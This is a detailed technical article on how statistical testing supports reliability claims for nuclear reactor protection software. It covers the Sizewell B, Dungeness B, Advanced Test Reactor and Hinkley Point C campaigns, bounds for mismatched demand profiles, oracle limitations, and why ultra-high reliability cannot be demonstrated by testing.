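Engineers first list the plant faults that would place a demand on the protection system, such as a coolant leak, a failed pump or a faulty control rod, and estimate how often each occurs. Bishop and Povyakalo explain in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (2016) that the number of tests for each fault should be proportional to its frequency. If pump failures make up 30% of demands, about 1,500 of 5,000 tests should be pump failures.

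Each fault can develop in many ways. A pump may stop at once or run down slowly, with the reactor at full or reduced power, and with or without a sensor out for maintenance. The testers set a range of possible values for each of these details and draw one at random for every test.

A computer model of the plant then calculates how temperature, pressure, coolant flow and neutron flux (a measure of the reactor's power) would change after the fault. The model produces a set of curves because the protection system may respond to how fast a reading changes as well as to its value. A test harness, a computer connected to the protection system in place of the sensors, turns the curves into the electrical signals the sensors would have sent. The harness records whether and when the system sends a shutdown signal.

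Between tests, the testers reset the system to its starting state. This keeps the tests independent, a requirement set out by Kuball (2024), who has led EDF Energy's work on statistical testing. Bishop and Povyakalo note that operators also normally reset the protection system after a real shutdown. If the system's response does not depend on the time since the reset, the testers can start the next case immediately instead of waiting the months between real demands. At ten minutes a case, 5,000 tests take five weeks and 50,000 take almost a year.

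Finally, the oracle checks each response. Bishop and Povyakalo consider this relatively easy for a nuclear plant, because every simulated fault should end in a shutdown. But a system that always called for a shutdown would also pass such a test, so the oracle has to reject signals that come too early. It also has to reject signals that come too late. If the system also starts safety equipment, as Sizewell B's does, the oracle has to check that it starts the equipment each fault requires.

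An oracle that overlooks failures weakens the result in proportion. If it detects only half of them, 46,050 tests without a recorded failure support a pfd of 1 in 5,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. An oracle that is too strict raises false alarms, and someone then has to decide whether the protection system, the plant model, the harness or the oracle was at fault, which determines whether the campaign counts as failure-free.

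### Sizewell B's two protection systems

Betts and Welbourne (1992) explain in *Software safety assessment and the Sizewell B applications* that the station has two protection systems, a computer-based primary and a hard-wired secondary, and that each has four channels and acts when two of them agree. The American company Westinghouse supplied the primary system, which covers every fault the station's design has to withstand. In 1989 an energy minister told Parliament that the secondary system would protect against "the less unlikely faults" (Hansard, 1989). Because the secondary system covers fewer faults, the station would depend on the software alone for the rarest ones.

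Daly and Orme (1992), in *The reliability of the Sizewell 'B' reactor protection system*, found that the rates the assessors assigned to common mode failures, in which a single cause disables several channels at once, limited the reliability that could be claimed for either protection system. Random hardware failures did not limit it. A fault in shared software can cause a common mode failure, so a fifth or sixth channel would not have improved the claim much.

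Accounts of the case often say that the operator, Nuclear Electric, first sought a pfd of 1 in 10,000 for the primary system, but this is difficult to confirm. Littlewood and Wright, one of whom took part in discussions about the assessment, give the design requirement as 1 in 1,000, and Littlewood separately gives the same figure. If Nuclear Electric did start with 1 in 10,000, the later test was much too short to support it, because 5,000 demands without a failure give only 39% confidence in that figure.

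### The 5,000 simulated demands

*Dynamic testing of the primary protection system* (Tooley and Stokes, 1992) describes a plan to test a representative set of the equipment in the second half of 1992, using a harness built by Rolls-Royce and Associates. These tests were separate from Westinghouse's factory acceptance tests, which included checks on heat and radio interference (Delava and Van Tiggelen, 1992, *Integration and factory acceptance testing of the primary protection system*), and from the analysis of the code without running it (Ward, 1993, *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System*).

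Littlewood and Wright give the fullest explanation of the statistical test. They do not name the station, but the details match Sizewell B. The parties agreed that the operator's simulator could produce demands statistically representative of those in real operation, and that someone could correctly decide in each case whether the system had responded as it should. The system then had to handle 5,000 demands without a failure. A claim of at most 1 failure in 1,000 demands at 99% confidence requires only 4,603 failure-free demands, and the extra 397 raise the confidence to 99.3%.

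Bishop and Povyakalo report that the final version of the system was tested on 5,000 simulated demands to support this claim. The tests planned for 1992 may have been part of that campaign or an earlier round of testing. The regulator had still not finished assessing the system in October 1993 (Hansard, 1993), so the software may have changed after the first tests.

The sources also disagree about why the test took place. According to Littlewood and Wright, the operator volunteered it, and it was not part of the licensing process, which relied on qualitative arguments. Bishop and Povyakalo describe it as part of the independent confidence building that the regulator required. The regulator was then the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, a predecessor of ONR. According to Hansard, a minister said that the inspectorate wanted excellence of production, independent assessment of the design and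 "a comprehensive testing from prototype through to production". Tooley and Stokes, writing before the tests, called them part of the safety demonstration.

These accounts are compatible if the inspectorate required extensive testing and Nuclear Electric chose to use some of it to support a statistical claim. Littlewood was probably better placed to know what the parties had agreed, because he worked on the subject at the time, while Bishop and Povyakalo wrote more than twenty years later. The test mattered to the licence even if it received no formal credit, because a single failure would have forced a repair.

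Neither account gives the number of disagreements between the system and the oracle, or explains how the engineers resolved any. The engineers must have counted none of them as a failure, because one failure in 5,000 demands would not have supported the 99% claim. But they could have traced any number of disagreements to the simulator, the harness or the oracle and still reported no failures. Without a record of those decisions, an outsider who checks the arithmetic of the claim still cannot confirm that all 5,000 responses were correct.

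An official study group chaired by Littlewood recommended that the organisations involved record their experience of licensing the primary system in as much detail as feasible, while memories were fresh (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998, *The use of computers in safety-critical applications*).

### What critics said at the time

Critics focused on the program's length and the secondary system's limited coverage. According to The Independent's *Doubts are voiced on Sizewell safety* (1992), members of the government's advisory committee on nuclear safety feared that software this complex would contain undetected design faults, and that the backup did not cover every fault. The inspectorate had also asked Nuclear Electric to consider extending the backup as a "prudent" measure. A company spokesman denied that the backup was inadequate and said that Nuclear Electric would meet its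 legal duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable.

In January 1993 a British Computer Society task force sent the inspectorate an open letter with seven recommendations. Wilkie (1993), in *Doubts raised over safety at Sizewell*, reported that the task force thought it unsatisfactory to depend on every item in a 100,000-line program. The task force also found gaps in the demonstration that the program met its specification, so some errors might remain, and suggested upgrading the secondary system. Roy White, who managed control and instrumentation at Sizewell for Nuclear Electric, replied that the safety case did not depend on the software working perfectly.

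The public took an interest too. The minister, Tim Eggar, told Parliament that he had received six letters from MPs on behalf of constituents and that his officials had answered about 300 pre-printed postcards (Hansard, 1993). In March he reported that the inspectorate thought the Society's letter raised no safety issues beyond those its own assessment was already covering, and that Nuclear Electric saw no need to change the system (Hansard, 1993).

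White's reply answers the complaint about length well, because software can have a pfd of 1 in 1,000 and still contain faults that demands seldom trigger.

The statistical test does little to settle the concern about the secondary system. Suppose the station has one demand a year and the testers draw cases in proportion to their frequency. The 5,000 tests then represent 5,000 years of service. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 years would probably not appear among them, yet the station relies on the software alone for faults of this kind. The pfd of 1 in 1,000 is an average over all demands, dominated by common ones, so multiplying it by the rare fault's frequency does not show that an unprotected fault would occur only once in ten million years. Software that missed the rare fault every time could still pass the tests. Testers can avoid this by adding cases of rare faults, though the accounts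 of the Sizewell B campaign do not mention any.

In October 1993 the BBC reported on a study by the Health and Safety Executive, the inspectorate's parent body. In a mailing-list message, *Software safety on UK national news*, Bowen (1993) wrote that the Executive considered the software high in quality but doubted that it could achieve the claimed safety levels. Parnas, who had proposed restarting the test count after every repair, also voiced concerns in the broadcast. Bowen had seen only the news item, so his account of the study is second-hand.

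In 1998, three years after Sizewell B began generating electricity, the study group led by Littlewood concluded that only "quite modest" levels of software reliability can be demonstrated and that safety cases should not require more. The group thought computers had a good record in safety-critical work so far, but warned that this record was much too short to show that any of the systems was free of design faults.

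### A smaller claim at Dungeness B

The data processing system at Dungeness B, which presented alarms to the operators, was obsolete, and EDF Energy needed to replace it to extend the station's life. The replacement used a different technology and a large amount of software. Because it was not a reactor protection system, the reliability claim was modest. Gough and Kuball (2014), in *Application of Statistical Testing to the Data Processing and Control System*, set out to show that the more critical parts of the software had a pfd below 1 in 100.

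Gough and Kuball's 395 tests without a failure gave at least 98% confidence that the software met the target. The formula for failure-free tests gives the same result, and 64 more tests would have raised the confidence to 99%. Running the tests required many supporting tools and procedures. Much of this work does not depend on the number of tests, because even a short campaign needs a model of the demands, a test harness and an oracle. Supporting a claim of 1 failure in 1,000 demands would have taken ten times as many tests but probably much less than ten times the work.

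The result covers only the tested parts. It also assumes that the less critical software cannot disturb them, for example by using up shared memory or processor time. Statistical tests of the critical parts alone would not reveal such a fault.

### Ten thousand cases at the Advanced Test Reactor

Chu, Varuttamaseni and colleagues (2017), in *Development of A Statistical Testing Approach for Quantifying Safety-Related Digital System*, tested the digital loop operating control system for loop 2A of the Advanced Test Reactor at Idaho National Laboratory. The reactor irradiates experiments, some of them in loops of pressurised water that pass through its core. Each loop has its own temperature, pressure and flow, which the control system regulates, and the system can also shut the reactor down.

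Chu and colleagues took the demands from the reactor's own probabilistic safety assessment (PSA), which includes a model of how events in loop 2A could cause a reactivity insertion, a change that speeds up the chain reaction in the core. The model breaks this accident down into cutsets, which are combinations of equipment failures and other events that are just sufficient to cause it. One cutset might be a pump that stops together with a standby pump that does not start. They sampled from these cutsets so that the test cases reflected the reactor's risk model.

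A cutset does not specify when the pump stops or how quickly the flow falls. To supply these details, the researchers grouped the cutsets by their physical effect on the loop and wrote thirteen probabilistic models that varied the timing, how components failed and how the controlled variables behaved. They then used RELAP5, a program that simulates the flow and temperature of water in reactors, to calculate the readings for each case. An automated platform in Idaho fed the readings to the control system and recorded when it signalled a shutdown.

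None of the 10,000 cases triggered a fault in the software's logic or a random hardware failure. One apparent failure did not recur when the researchers tried to reproduce it, and they attributed it to the test equipment's setup. In a few other cases, the system called for a shutdown earlier or later than expected. The researchers repeated tests, sorted the delays by the variable that prompted the shutdown and corrected them statistically. They concluded that the likely cause was inaccuracy in the modules that convert between electrical signals and numbers.

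The failure that did not recur is the most important of these anomalies. Software failures are systematic, so something must have differed the first time. It may have been the test equipment, as the researchers decided, but an unnoticed difference in the system's internal state or timing would have looked the same to them. Counting the event as a failure would change the 99% bound from 1 in 2,170 to about 1 in 1,500 and, with a uniform prior, double the expected pfd from 1 in 10,002 to 1 in 5,001. The conclusion is not very sensitive to this judgement, but in a campaign with an exact target, one such event could decide whether the software passes.

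The result covers the system's hardware and internal communications as well as its software, because the researchers tested the system as a unit. It applies only to the demands in the sample, which all came from one type of accident in one loop. The NRC took the study to show that the method is feasible for safety systems in nuclear power stations. But a power station's protection system must handle many more kinds of fault, and testing its response to each requires a plant model as good as the one for loop 2A.

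All three campaigns ended without a counted failure, which raises the question of whether statistical tests find faults when they exist. The University of Bristol's *Statistical testing validates new protection software for nuclear power stations* describes a case in which they did. University researchers statistically tested turret-control software that had already been through standard industrial tests, and found every fault the standard tests had found, plus some new ones. The university wrote this account to show a national research assessment the value of its work, so it had reason to choose a favourable example. The case is still evidence that random tests can reveal faults that remain after conventional testing.

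### The protection system for Hinkley Point C

Hinkley Point C will have two EPR reactors, designed by EDF and the French supplier Areva, whose reactor business is now called Framatome. According to EDF Energy (2012), the companies added statistical testing to the design's safety report in March 2011, in a new section on justifying software-based systems.

The companies proposed 5,000 tests on the real equipment and possibly 50,000 on a simulator as a research project. The regulator, ONR, replied in *Protection System Independent Confidence Building Measures* that it still expected 50,000. It asked the companies to work out how many tests were reasonably practicable and to plan early enough that testing would not delay the station's start-up.

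At 99% confidence, 5,000 tests support about the same pfd as at Sizewell B, while 50,000 support a pfd of 1 in 10,000, the lowest figure that ONR credits to one computer-based system. Simulated hardware lets testers run many copies at once. However, a simulator may not reproduce a fault that depends on the timing or behaviour of the real processors, so the result also depends on how accurately the simulator reproduces them.

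ONR also insisted that the tests use the final version of the software, after the factory acceptance tests. Testing can therefore begin only when the supplier has stopped making changes, near the end of the project.

By 2017 the plan for Hinkley Point C matched ONR's expectation. The University of Bristol quotes the operator's proposal to run 50,000 tests at 99% confidence on the final software release, covering the core of the protection system and its interface units. Hitachi and Westinghouse also included statistical testing in their plans for the reactors they hoped to build in Britain.

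Progress since then is harder to follow. Bishop and Povyakalo wrote in 2020 that reliability testing was under way for the new stations, but in November 2021 ONR was still examining the arrangements for the factory tests that are supposed to precede it (*Inspection of factory acceptance testing of the protection system*, 2021). In March 2024, Framatome was carrying out functional tests at Erlangen in Germany on version 2 of the system, which was effectively the software to be delivered to the site (ONR, 2024). The inspector judged the arrangements appropriate.

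Any statistical tests the operator ran by 2020 must therefore have used an earlier version. They may have been useful for trying out the harness and the plant models, but under ONR's condition they do not count toward the 50,000 unless the operator can show that the later changes did not matter. Neither EDF nor ONR appears to have published results from the full campaign by October 2026.

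## What happens when test demands differ from real ones?

If the protection system for Hinkley Point C passes all 50,000 planned tests, the result will support a pfd of about 1 in 10,000 for the mix of demands that the testers chose. The station will meet whatever mix the plant produces. Suppose the software has the fault from the earlier example, which makes it miss one in ten demands of kind C, where the pressure falls slowly while a sensor is out for maintenance. The testers assumed that C makes up 0.1% of demands, which gives a pfd of 1 in 10,000. If C really makes up 1%:

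pfd = 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000

The system is then ten times less reliable than the testers believed, although the code is the same and every test result still stands.

A run of 46,050 tests in the assumed proportions includes 46 C demands, and about one such run in 130 would miss the fault. A run of 5,000 tests, the number run at Sizewell B, includes five C demands and would have a 59% chance of missing the fault.

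### Why the real mix is uncertain

Serious demands are too rare for anyone to estimate their frequency by counting them. If a fault occurs on average once in 1,000 years, a station has a 94% chance of never seeing it in sixty years of operation. Even if similar stations had run for a combined 1,000 years without the fault, its frequency could still be as high as once in 330 years (at 95% confidence).

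Analysts therefore calculate the frequency with a model that combines the failure rates of pumps, valves and operators. ONR expects licensees to justify such models and allow for the uncertainty in their inputs. Analysts usually work with best estimates, so the true frequency may well be higher than the one the testers used.

The mix can also change after the tests. If the operator starts servicing sensors while the reactor is running, instead of during shutdowns, more demands will occur while a sensor is out of service, and C will become more common.

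Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the mix of inputs in future use must be identical to the mix in the test record, not just similar. They give the example of software with a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. In this mode, the software does not perform its critical function. The supplier's records do not include this combination because nobody regards maintenance as normal use. If it occurs occasionally in the new application, the software will fail there, even though the inputs otherwise match those in the records.

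The standard formula requires test demands and real demands to have the same mix, but a small mismatch can do only limited harm. If the mismatch affects one demand in 100,000, it can raise the pfd by at most 1 in 100,000, even if the software fails on all of those demands. The maintenance mode is dangerous because nobody knew about it, so nobody could estimate how often it would occur.

### A bound for a different mix

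Bishop and Povyakalo show how to recalculate the bound for a new mix of demands without repeating the tests. Their method requires testers to sort demands into non-overlapping kinds and count the tests of each kind. As usual, the tests must also be independent, the oracle must catch every failure, and no test may fail.

For each kind i, let pᵢ be its share of real demands, nᵢ the number of tests of that kind, and qᵢ the unknown probability that the software fails on such a demand. Then:

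pfd = sum of pᵢ × qᵢ

chance of passing every test = product of (1 − qᵢ)^nᵢ

At 99% confidence, the bound is the highest pfd that any set of qᵢ values could produce while still having at least a 1% chance of passing every test. Finding it exactly takes a numerical search. Bishop and Povyakalo replace (1 − q)^n with e^(−qn), which is never smaller, so the shortcut can only make the bound more pessimistic. The condition on the qᵢ values then becomes:

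sum of qᵢ × nᵢ ≤ ln(1/0.01) = 4.6

This works like a budget. The tests leave room for a total of 4.6, and a high failure probability on a kind of demand with many tests uses it up quickly. The worst case spends the whole budget on the kind with the fewest tests relative to its share of real demands:

bound = 4.6 × the largest value of pᵢ/nᵢ

If the test mix matches the real one, pᵢ/nᵢ is 1/N for every kind, where N is the total number of tests, and the bound is 4.6/N. Otherwise, that bound is multiplied by the largest ratio of a kind's share of real demands to its share of the tests. For C the ratio is 1% to 0.1%, or 10, so 46,050 tests support a pfd of 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. Assigning the whole budget of 4.6 to the 46 C tests gives a failure probability of 0.1 for C demands, which is the fault in the example.

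The formula works best when the worst-affected kind of demand has had at least five tests at 99% confidence, or three at 95%. With fewer, it remains safe but can be far too pessimistic, because it may imply that the software fails on more than 100% of those demands. Bishop and Povyakalo warn that the bound could rise a hundredfold if testers assume a rare kind makes up one demand in a million when it might really make up one in 10,000. A hundredfold rise could happen only in a campaign of several million tests. A run of 46,050 would probably include no demands of this kind, and they could add at most their own share, 1 in 10,000, to the pfd, so the bound would double.

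### What the extra tests cost

Bishop and Povyakalo apply the method to 3,000 failure-free tests of five kinds of demand. If the test mix matches real demands, these tests support a pfd of at most 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. The rarest kind has only six tests, or 0.2% of the total. They then assume that any kind's share of real demands could be up to ten percentage points higher than its share of the tests, and add tests to compensate.

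| Test plan | Total tests | Worst-case bound |
|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 3,000 | 1 in 25 |
| 300 more tests of the rarest kind | 3,300 | 1 in 440 |
| 300 more tests of every kind | 4,500 | 1 in 1,000 |

The first 300 extra tests close most of the gap. Some of it remains because the next rarest kind of demand, with 234 tests, might also be more common than expected. Increasing the test campaign by half closes the gap completely.

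The number of extra tests needed for a kind of demand is N multiplied by the possible increase in its share. In a run of 46,050 tests, allowing for C's share to rise from 0.1% to as much as 1% takes 46,050 × 0.009, or about 415, more C tests. At ten minutes each, these take less than three days. They would also almost certainly reveal the fault, since a program that misses one C demand in ten has practically no chance of handling all 461 C tests correctly.

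Testers need many more tests if they know very little about the mix of demands. Suppose each of ten kinds might make up anything from none to 30% of demands. To support a pfd of 1 in 1,000 at 99% confidence, testers then need about 1,380 tests of each kind, which adds up to three times the usual total. If any kind might make up all the demands, they need ten times the usual total.

*Black Box Testing for Functional Safety* (Kuball, 2024) describes EDF Energy's tests of relays that protect the motors of gas circulators, which drive coolant through the company's gas-cooled reactors. In each of four operating sequences, such as start-up, the testers gave equal weight to four protection functions, including overcurrent and earth faults. The method supports equal weights when testers don't know the real mix of demands. If every demand in a sequence were an earth fault, the bound would rise fourfold,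 whereas with unequal weights it could rise further. Four times as many tests, 1,836 instead of 459, would support the target of 1 in 100 at 99% confidence for any mix of the four functions.

Bishop and Povyakalo also check an older formula by W. Ehrenberger (2013), which adds up pᵢ²/nᵢ over all the kinds of demand instead of taking the worst one. If the rarest of the five kinds really makes up 10.2% of demands, the older formula gives a pfd of about 1 in 170, while the true bound is 1 in 25. (Bishop and Povyakalo print 1 in 480 for the older formula, apparently because they left out the factor for the confidence level.) An assessor should not accept a result in a safety case that relies on the older formula.

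### The Finnish report's approach

Korhonen and colleagues identified the same problem in their 1997 report for the Finnish regulator. They say that a wrong operational profile biases the estimate, and that the worst case is a profile that concentrates the tests in a very small part of the possible inputs. They did not calculate the effect because an analyst would first have to model how the true and approximate profiles are related.

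They suggest using Markov chains, which describe a profile as a set of states with a probability for each move from one state to the next. For example, the states might be steady pressure, then falling pressure, then falling pressure with a sensor missing. Two profiles described this way differ only in a finite list of probabilities, which makes them easier to compare.

Bishop and Povyakalo's method needs much less information, only an upper limit on each kind of demand's share of real demands. It also quantifies the clustering problem described in the Finnish warning, because tests that concentrate on a few kinds leave the others with a high ratio of real demands to tests. A Markov chain could still help describe events within one kind of demand, where order and timing matter.

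Neither approach helps with a kind of demand that nobody has listed. No test covers it, so the software might fail on every such demand, and the pfd could be as high as that kind's share of real demands. A claim of 1 in 10,000 therefore includes a judgement that all the unlisted kinds together make up much less than one demand in 10,000.

### Simplified transients

The bound allows for errors in how often each kind of demand occurs, but the tests of each kind still have to resemble the real demands of that kind. In the example, the pressure falls at a dangerous speed in one C demand out of ten. If the real figure is five out of ten, the pfd is five times higher, even if C's share is exactly right. Testers can split C into bands by speed and apply the method to the bands. This works for any feature that they think of and can estimate, but every split adds another uncertain share.

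Simulated demands are also simpler than real ones. Kuball describes EDF Energy's tests of a detector that should raise an alarm when a strain reading changes by more than 60 units in seven seconds. Real readings can be noisy and curved, but the testers used straight ramps, based on expert advice, with random variations. Some ramps were fast but not fast enough to raise an alarm, and others were very fast but too short to raise one.

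The tests, more than 3,000 in all, still found a fault. The device did not raise an alarm for some ramps just beyond the limit because it rounded the time interval in its settings down to the nearest five seconds, which the documentation did not mention. A steady rise of ten units a second adds 70 units in seven seconds but only 50 in five, so it would presumably not have triggered the alarm. The testers changed the settings and ran a new set of tests without a failure.

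Simple ramps were good at finding this fault because many of them came close to the limit. They would not reveal a fault that only noise triggers, such as a filter that restarts its calculation whenever the reading dips. No calculation can show how often such a fault would matter, because none of the tests includes that noise.

ONR recommends running the full system on site for an extended period before active commissioning, with real plant inputs as far as practicable. For a reactor safety system of the highest class, it gives twelve months as an example. The run exposes the software to real noise but rarely, if ever, to a real demand. Nobody has tested noise and an accident together, so the operator has to argue that the software would cope with both.

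Bishop and Povyakalo suggest a way to use the formula without a list of demands. Testers count how often each segment of the code runs during testing and compare that with how often it would run in service. If a segment runs once in 1,000 tests but once in 100 real demands, the bound rises tenfold. The comparison would reveal an error-handling routine that the tests rarely use. However, the method assumes that every run of a segment is equally likely to fail, whatever data the segment receives. The fault in the C example might be in code that runs on every demand and fails only at certain speeds. The counts from testing and service would then match, and the recalculated bound would still be ten times too low.

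### Internal state

Because the tests all start from the same state, they do not cover a real demand that comes months after the last restart. If the time since the restart counts as part of the demand, nearly all real demands are of an untested kind, and the formula gives no useful bound. Testing 459 copies that had each been running for months, with no failures, would support only a claim that the software fails on fewer than 1 in 100 demands, at 99% confidence.

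In practice, the claim depends on showing from the design that the software's history doesn't affect its response. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software therefore requires designers to minimise the information that software keeps from one execution cycle to the next, and ONR gives similar advice specifically to make statistical testing easier. Ladkin and Littlewood allow assessors to exclude from the statistics any run that did not begin in the proper starting state, provided they can recognise every such run. Excluding these runs keeps the test record valid, but in operation the system must still respond to real demands that arrive when it is in the wrong state.

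EDF Energy deliberately added a broken wire, a loss of power or a power interruption to about 10% of the strain detector's tests. These disturbances cover conditions that a test from a clean start would miss. They are probably much rarer in service, so ordinary demands make up too small a share of the tests, but this raises the bound by no more than 11%.

### One channel standing for four

When testers can get the hardware for only one component, as at Sizewell B and Hinkley Point C, they may have to test one channel in place of all four. If all four run the same software on the same inputs, the result for one is a fair guide to how that software responds.

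In service, however, the channels receive slightly different inputs. Each has its own sensors, and ONR advises against running redundant channels in step unless doing so improves safety, so the timing between them can vary too. A single-channel test is especially weak for demands like C, where a sensor is out for maintenance. One channel may then have no valid reading, and the system has to decide correctly using the other three.

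EDF Energy had a similar difficulty with the strain detector, which sends its output to a second device that displays alarms. No facility could run large numbers of tests on the two together, so the testers tested each device separately, against a stricter target than the pair's. About 3,000 failure-free tests of each would support a pfd of 1 in 650 for the pair at 99% confidence, which is better than the target of 1 in 100. That figure excludes faults in the connection between the devices. The testers fed the alarm display random on-off signals to imitate the detector, and it is a matter of judgement whether these were realistic enough.

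### An oracle that repeats the specification's errors

If an oracle misses failures at random, testers who know the proportion missed can easily correct the bound. Missing every failure of a certain type is much worse. Korhonen and colleagues point out that dynamic testing compares a system with its specification, so it can only reveal differences between the two. Suppose the specification sets the wrong pressure limit for C demands. The software and the oracle both use that limit, and all 46,050 tests pass. More tests would not help, because the oracle would mark every wrong response as correct.

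Testers can reduce this risk by basing the oracle on something other than the specification. When EDF Energy replaced an obsolete controller for a steam relief valve, Kuball's colleagues compared the new controller with both a model of it and the old one. The comparison revealed a configuration error that arose because the engineers lacked information about the new controller's internal algorithm. Comparison with the old controller can also reveal an error in the new specification, unless the engineers copied that error from the old one.

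Testers of protection systems can also use the plant model to check whether each shutdown came early enough to keep the reactor within safe limits. This check doesn't depend on the software's specification, but it relies on the same model that produced the test signals. If the model underestimates how fast the reactor heats up, the signals will change too slowly and the check will also accept shutdowns that come too late.

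People still have to decide what to do about unexpected results. During EDF Energy's tests, the alarm display took longer than expected to respond and to restart after a power loss, and its output flashed when an input changed. The testers discussed this with the manufacturer, accepted the behaviour and added it to the operating instructions. That decision is reasonable if the operators can wait that long for the alarm.

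## Why can neither more testing nor debugging records show far lower failure rates?

Even if testers have a perfect oracle and know the exact mix of real demands, the length of the test limits the failure rate they can claim. At ten minutes a test, supporting a claim of 1 failure in 10,000 demands at 99% confidence takes most of a year, so a claim of 1 in 10 million takes 876 years.

Some industries set even lower targets. Civil aviation's is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ per hour) for a critical system. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) mentions a processor for urban trains with a target of 10⁻¹² per hour. Such targets can be reasonable because, even at 10⁻⁹ per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a given critical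 system, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

The official aviation figure did not cover software faults, but Littlewood and Strigini saw no reason to exempt software when everything around it has a numerical target. They concluded that no available method could show, before a system enters service, that complex software meets such a target.

### An even chance of lasting as long again

A control system runs continuously, so testing it produces a number of hours without a failure instead of a number of demands. Littlewood and Strigini assume that the software fails at a constant but unknown rate of λ per hour, so the chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt).

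They imagine an observer who knows nothing about the software and, as with the uniform prior for a pfd, treats every value of λ as equally likely. After t₀ hours without a failure, the weight of each λ is t₀e^(−λt₀). The chance R of surviving another t hours is the average of e^(−λt) over these weights:

R = ∫ e^(−λt) × t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀/(t₀ + t)

where the integral runs from 0 to infinity. If t equals t₀, R is 1/2. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the observer should expect an even chance of a failure in the next 1,000 hours, and only a 1 in 11 chance of getting through the next 10,000.

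An observer must therefore see a billion failure-free hours, about 114,000 years, to have an even chance of a billion more. Even then, the probability that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour is only 63%. Raising that probability to 99% takes 4.6 billion failure-free hours, or about 526,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that the observer's prior is unrealistic. They chose it partly because the more usual way of representing ignorance gives no usable prediction when the software has never failed. A more favourable prior shortens the test, but only an extreme one shortens it enough. In one of their examples, an assessor who sees 1,000 failure-free hours gives the software an even chance of running for a million more without failure, but had already put that chance at 46% before the test.

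### More copies and faster tests

Software is easy to copy, so testers could divide the test hours among many machines. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculate how much time this would save for a flight control system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails on average once in 10 billion hours. One copy would take an average of 1.14 million years to produce its first failure, ten copies 114,000 years, and 10,000 copies 114 years. Butler and Finelli thought that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies, because each included a complete set of fault-tolerant hardware.

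The testers could also run each test faster than real time. For a system that just meets its target:

expected time to the first failure = time per test × inputs per flight ÷ allowed failure probability per flight

A flight control system receives about ten inputs a second and has to be tested on all of them. A system that receives inputs less often has far fewer to test. Butler and Finelli calculate how long testing would take to reach the same target if each test takes a tenth of a second.

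| How often the system receives an input | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| Ten times a second | 1.14 million years |
| Once a minute | 1,900 years |
| Once an hour | 32 years |
| Once a day | 1.3 years |
| Once a month | 16 days |

Butler and Finelli thought the lower rows were optimistic because a slow system usually takes longer to process each input, and they excluded such systems from their argument. A reactor protection system is the kind of exception they had in mind. At one demand a year, each ten-minute test represents a year of service, and a pfd of 1 in 10,000 is roughly 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. Butler and Finelli call anything below 10⁻⁷ per hour "ultrareliability" and consider it infeasible to demonstrate for flight control, but less than a year of testing can demonstrate it for a protection system.

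Testing protection systems therefore becomes impractical only at lower failure probabilities. Supporting a claim of 1 in 100,000 at 99% confidence takes nearly nine years of ten-minute tests, and supporting a claim of 1 in a million takes 88 years.

Cheaper computers have since moved the limit. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at their article after twenty years and accepted that testers can now run very long campaigns on emulators, programs that imitate the real hardware. Ten thousand emulated copies, each running a hundred times faster than real time, would complete a billion hours of simulated operation in six weeks.

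But with so many tests, other doubts matter more than statistical uncertainty. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that the software contains a fault that causes a failure once in a million hours and that the harness or the oracle cannot detect. The expected failure rate is then at least 0.01 × 10⁻⁶, or 10⁻⁸ per hour, ten times the aviation target. More testing on the same equipment would not reduce this minimum.

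### Extrapolating from a debugging record

Developers find and repair many faults before the final version exists, and a reliability growth model uses the record of those failures. Testers run the program until it fails, record how long it ran, repair the fault and run it again. If the program is improving, the intervals between failures get longer on average. The model fits a curve to these intervals, estimates the current mean time to failure and predicts how it will change with more testing.

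No single model works for every program, but analysts can check each model's earlier predictions against the program's later failures to learn which one to trust. Littlewood considers the resulting predictions accurate in many cases, though only at modest levels of reliability.

He and Strigini show why with data from testing a command and control system. The last column gives the total test time divided by the mean time to failure that the system achieved.

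| Failures so far | Total test time (seconds) | Estimated mean time to failure (seconds) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 | 37 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | 71 |

Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total test time grew almost twelvefold, while the mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. After nearly 21 hours of testing, the program still failed about every 18 minutes. If the trend between the first and last rows continued, it would take about 12,000 years of testing and repair to reach a mean time to failure of 1,000 hours. This is a crude extrapolation from one program, but Littlewood reports the same pattern in every data set his research centre has analysed.

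Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, estimate that a growth model may need several hundred hours of testing for every hour of mean time to failure that it demonstrates. A failure-free run of the final version needs only 4.6 hours per hour of mean time to failure, at 99% confidence. The comparison is a little unfair to growth models, because their test time includes finding the faults.

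### Faults that appear once in 5,000 years

The returns diminish because some faults cause failures much more often than others. In 1984 E. N. Adams of IBM published an analysis of problem reports for nine of the company's software products. He sorted the faults by how long the software would run, on average, before each one caused a failure. The average was 60,000 months, or 5,000 years, for about a third of the faults, and 19 months for the most troublesome ones, which made up at most about 1% of the total.

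In the first of the nine products, the rarest third of the faults account for less than 1% of all failures, while the most troublesome 2% account for about two-thirds. Testers tend to find the troublesome faults first, so early repairs improve the program a great deal. As the program fails less often, the next fault is harder to find, and repairing it improves the program less.

Butler and Finelli apply this to the aviation target, using data from Nagel and Skrivan's experiment on six programs. The failure probability per input fell as the testers removed each fault. For one program, it fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth, and a straight line fits the logarithms of these figures fairly well. To have a one in a billion chance of failing in a ten-hour flight, at ten inputs a second, the program needs a failure probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the line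 is extended, the program reaches that level after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault would take 340,000 years. The other five programs would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

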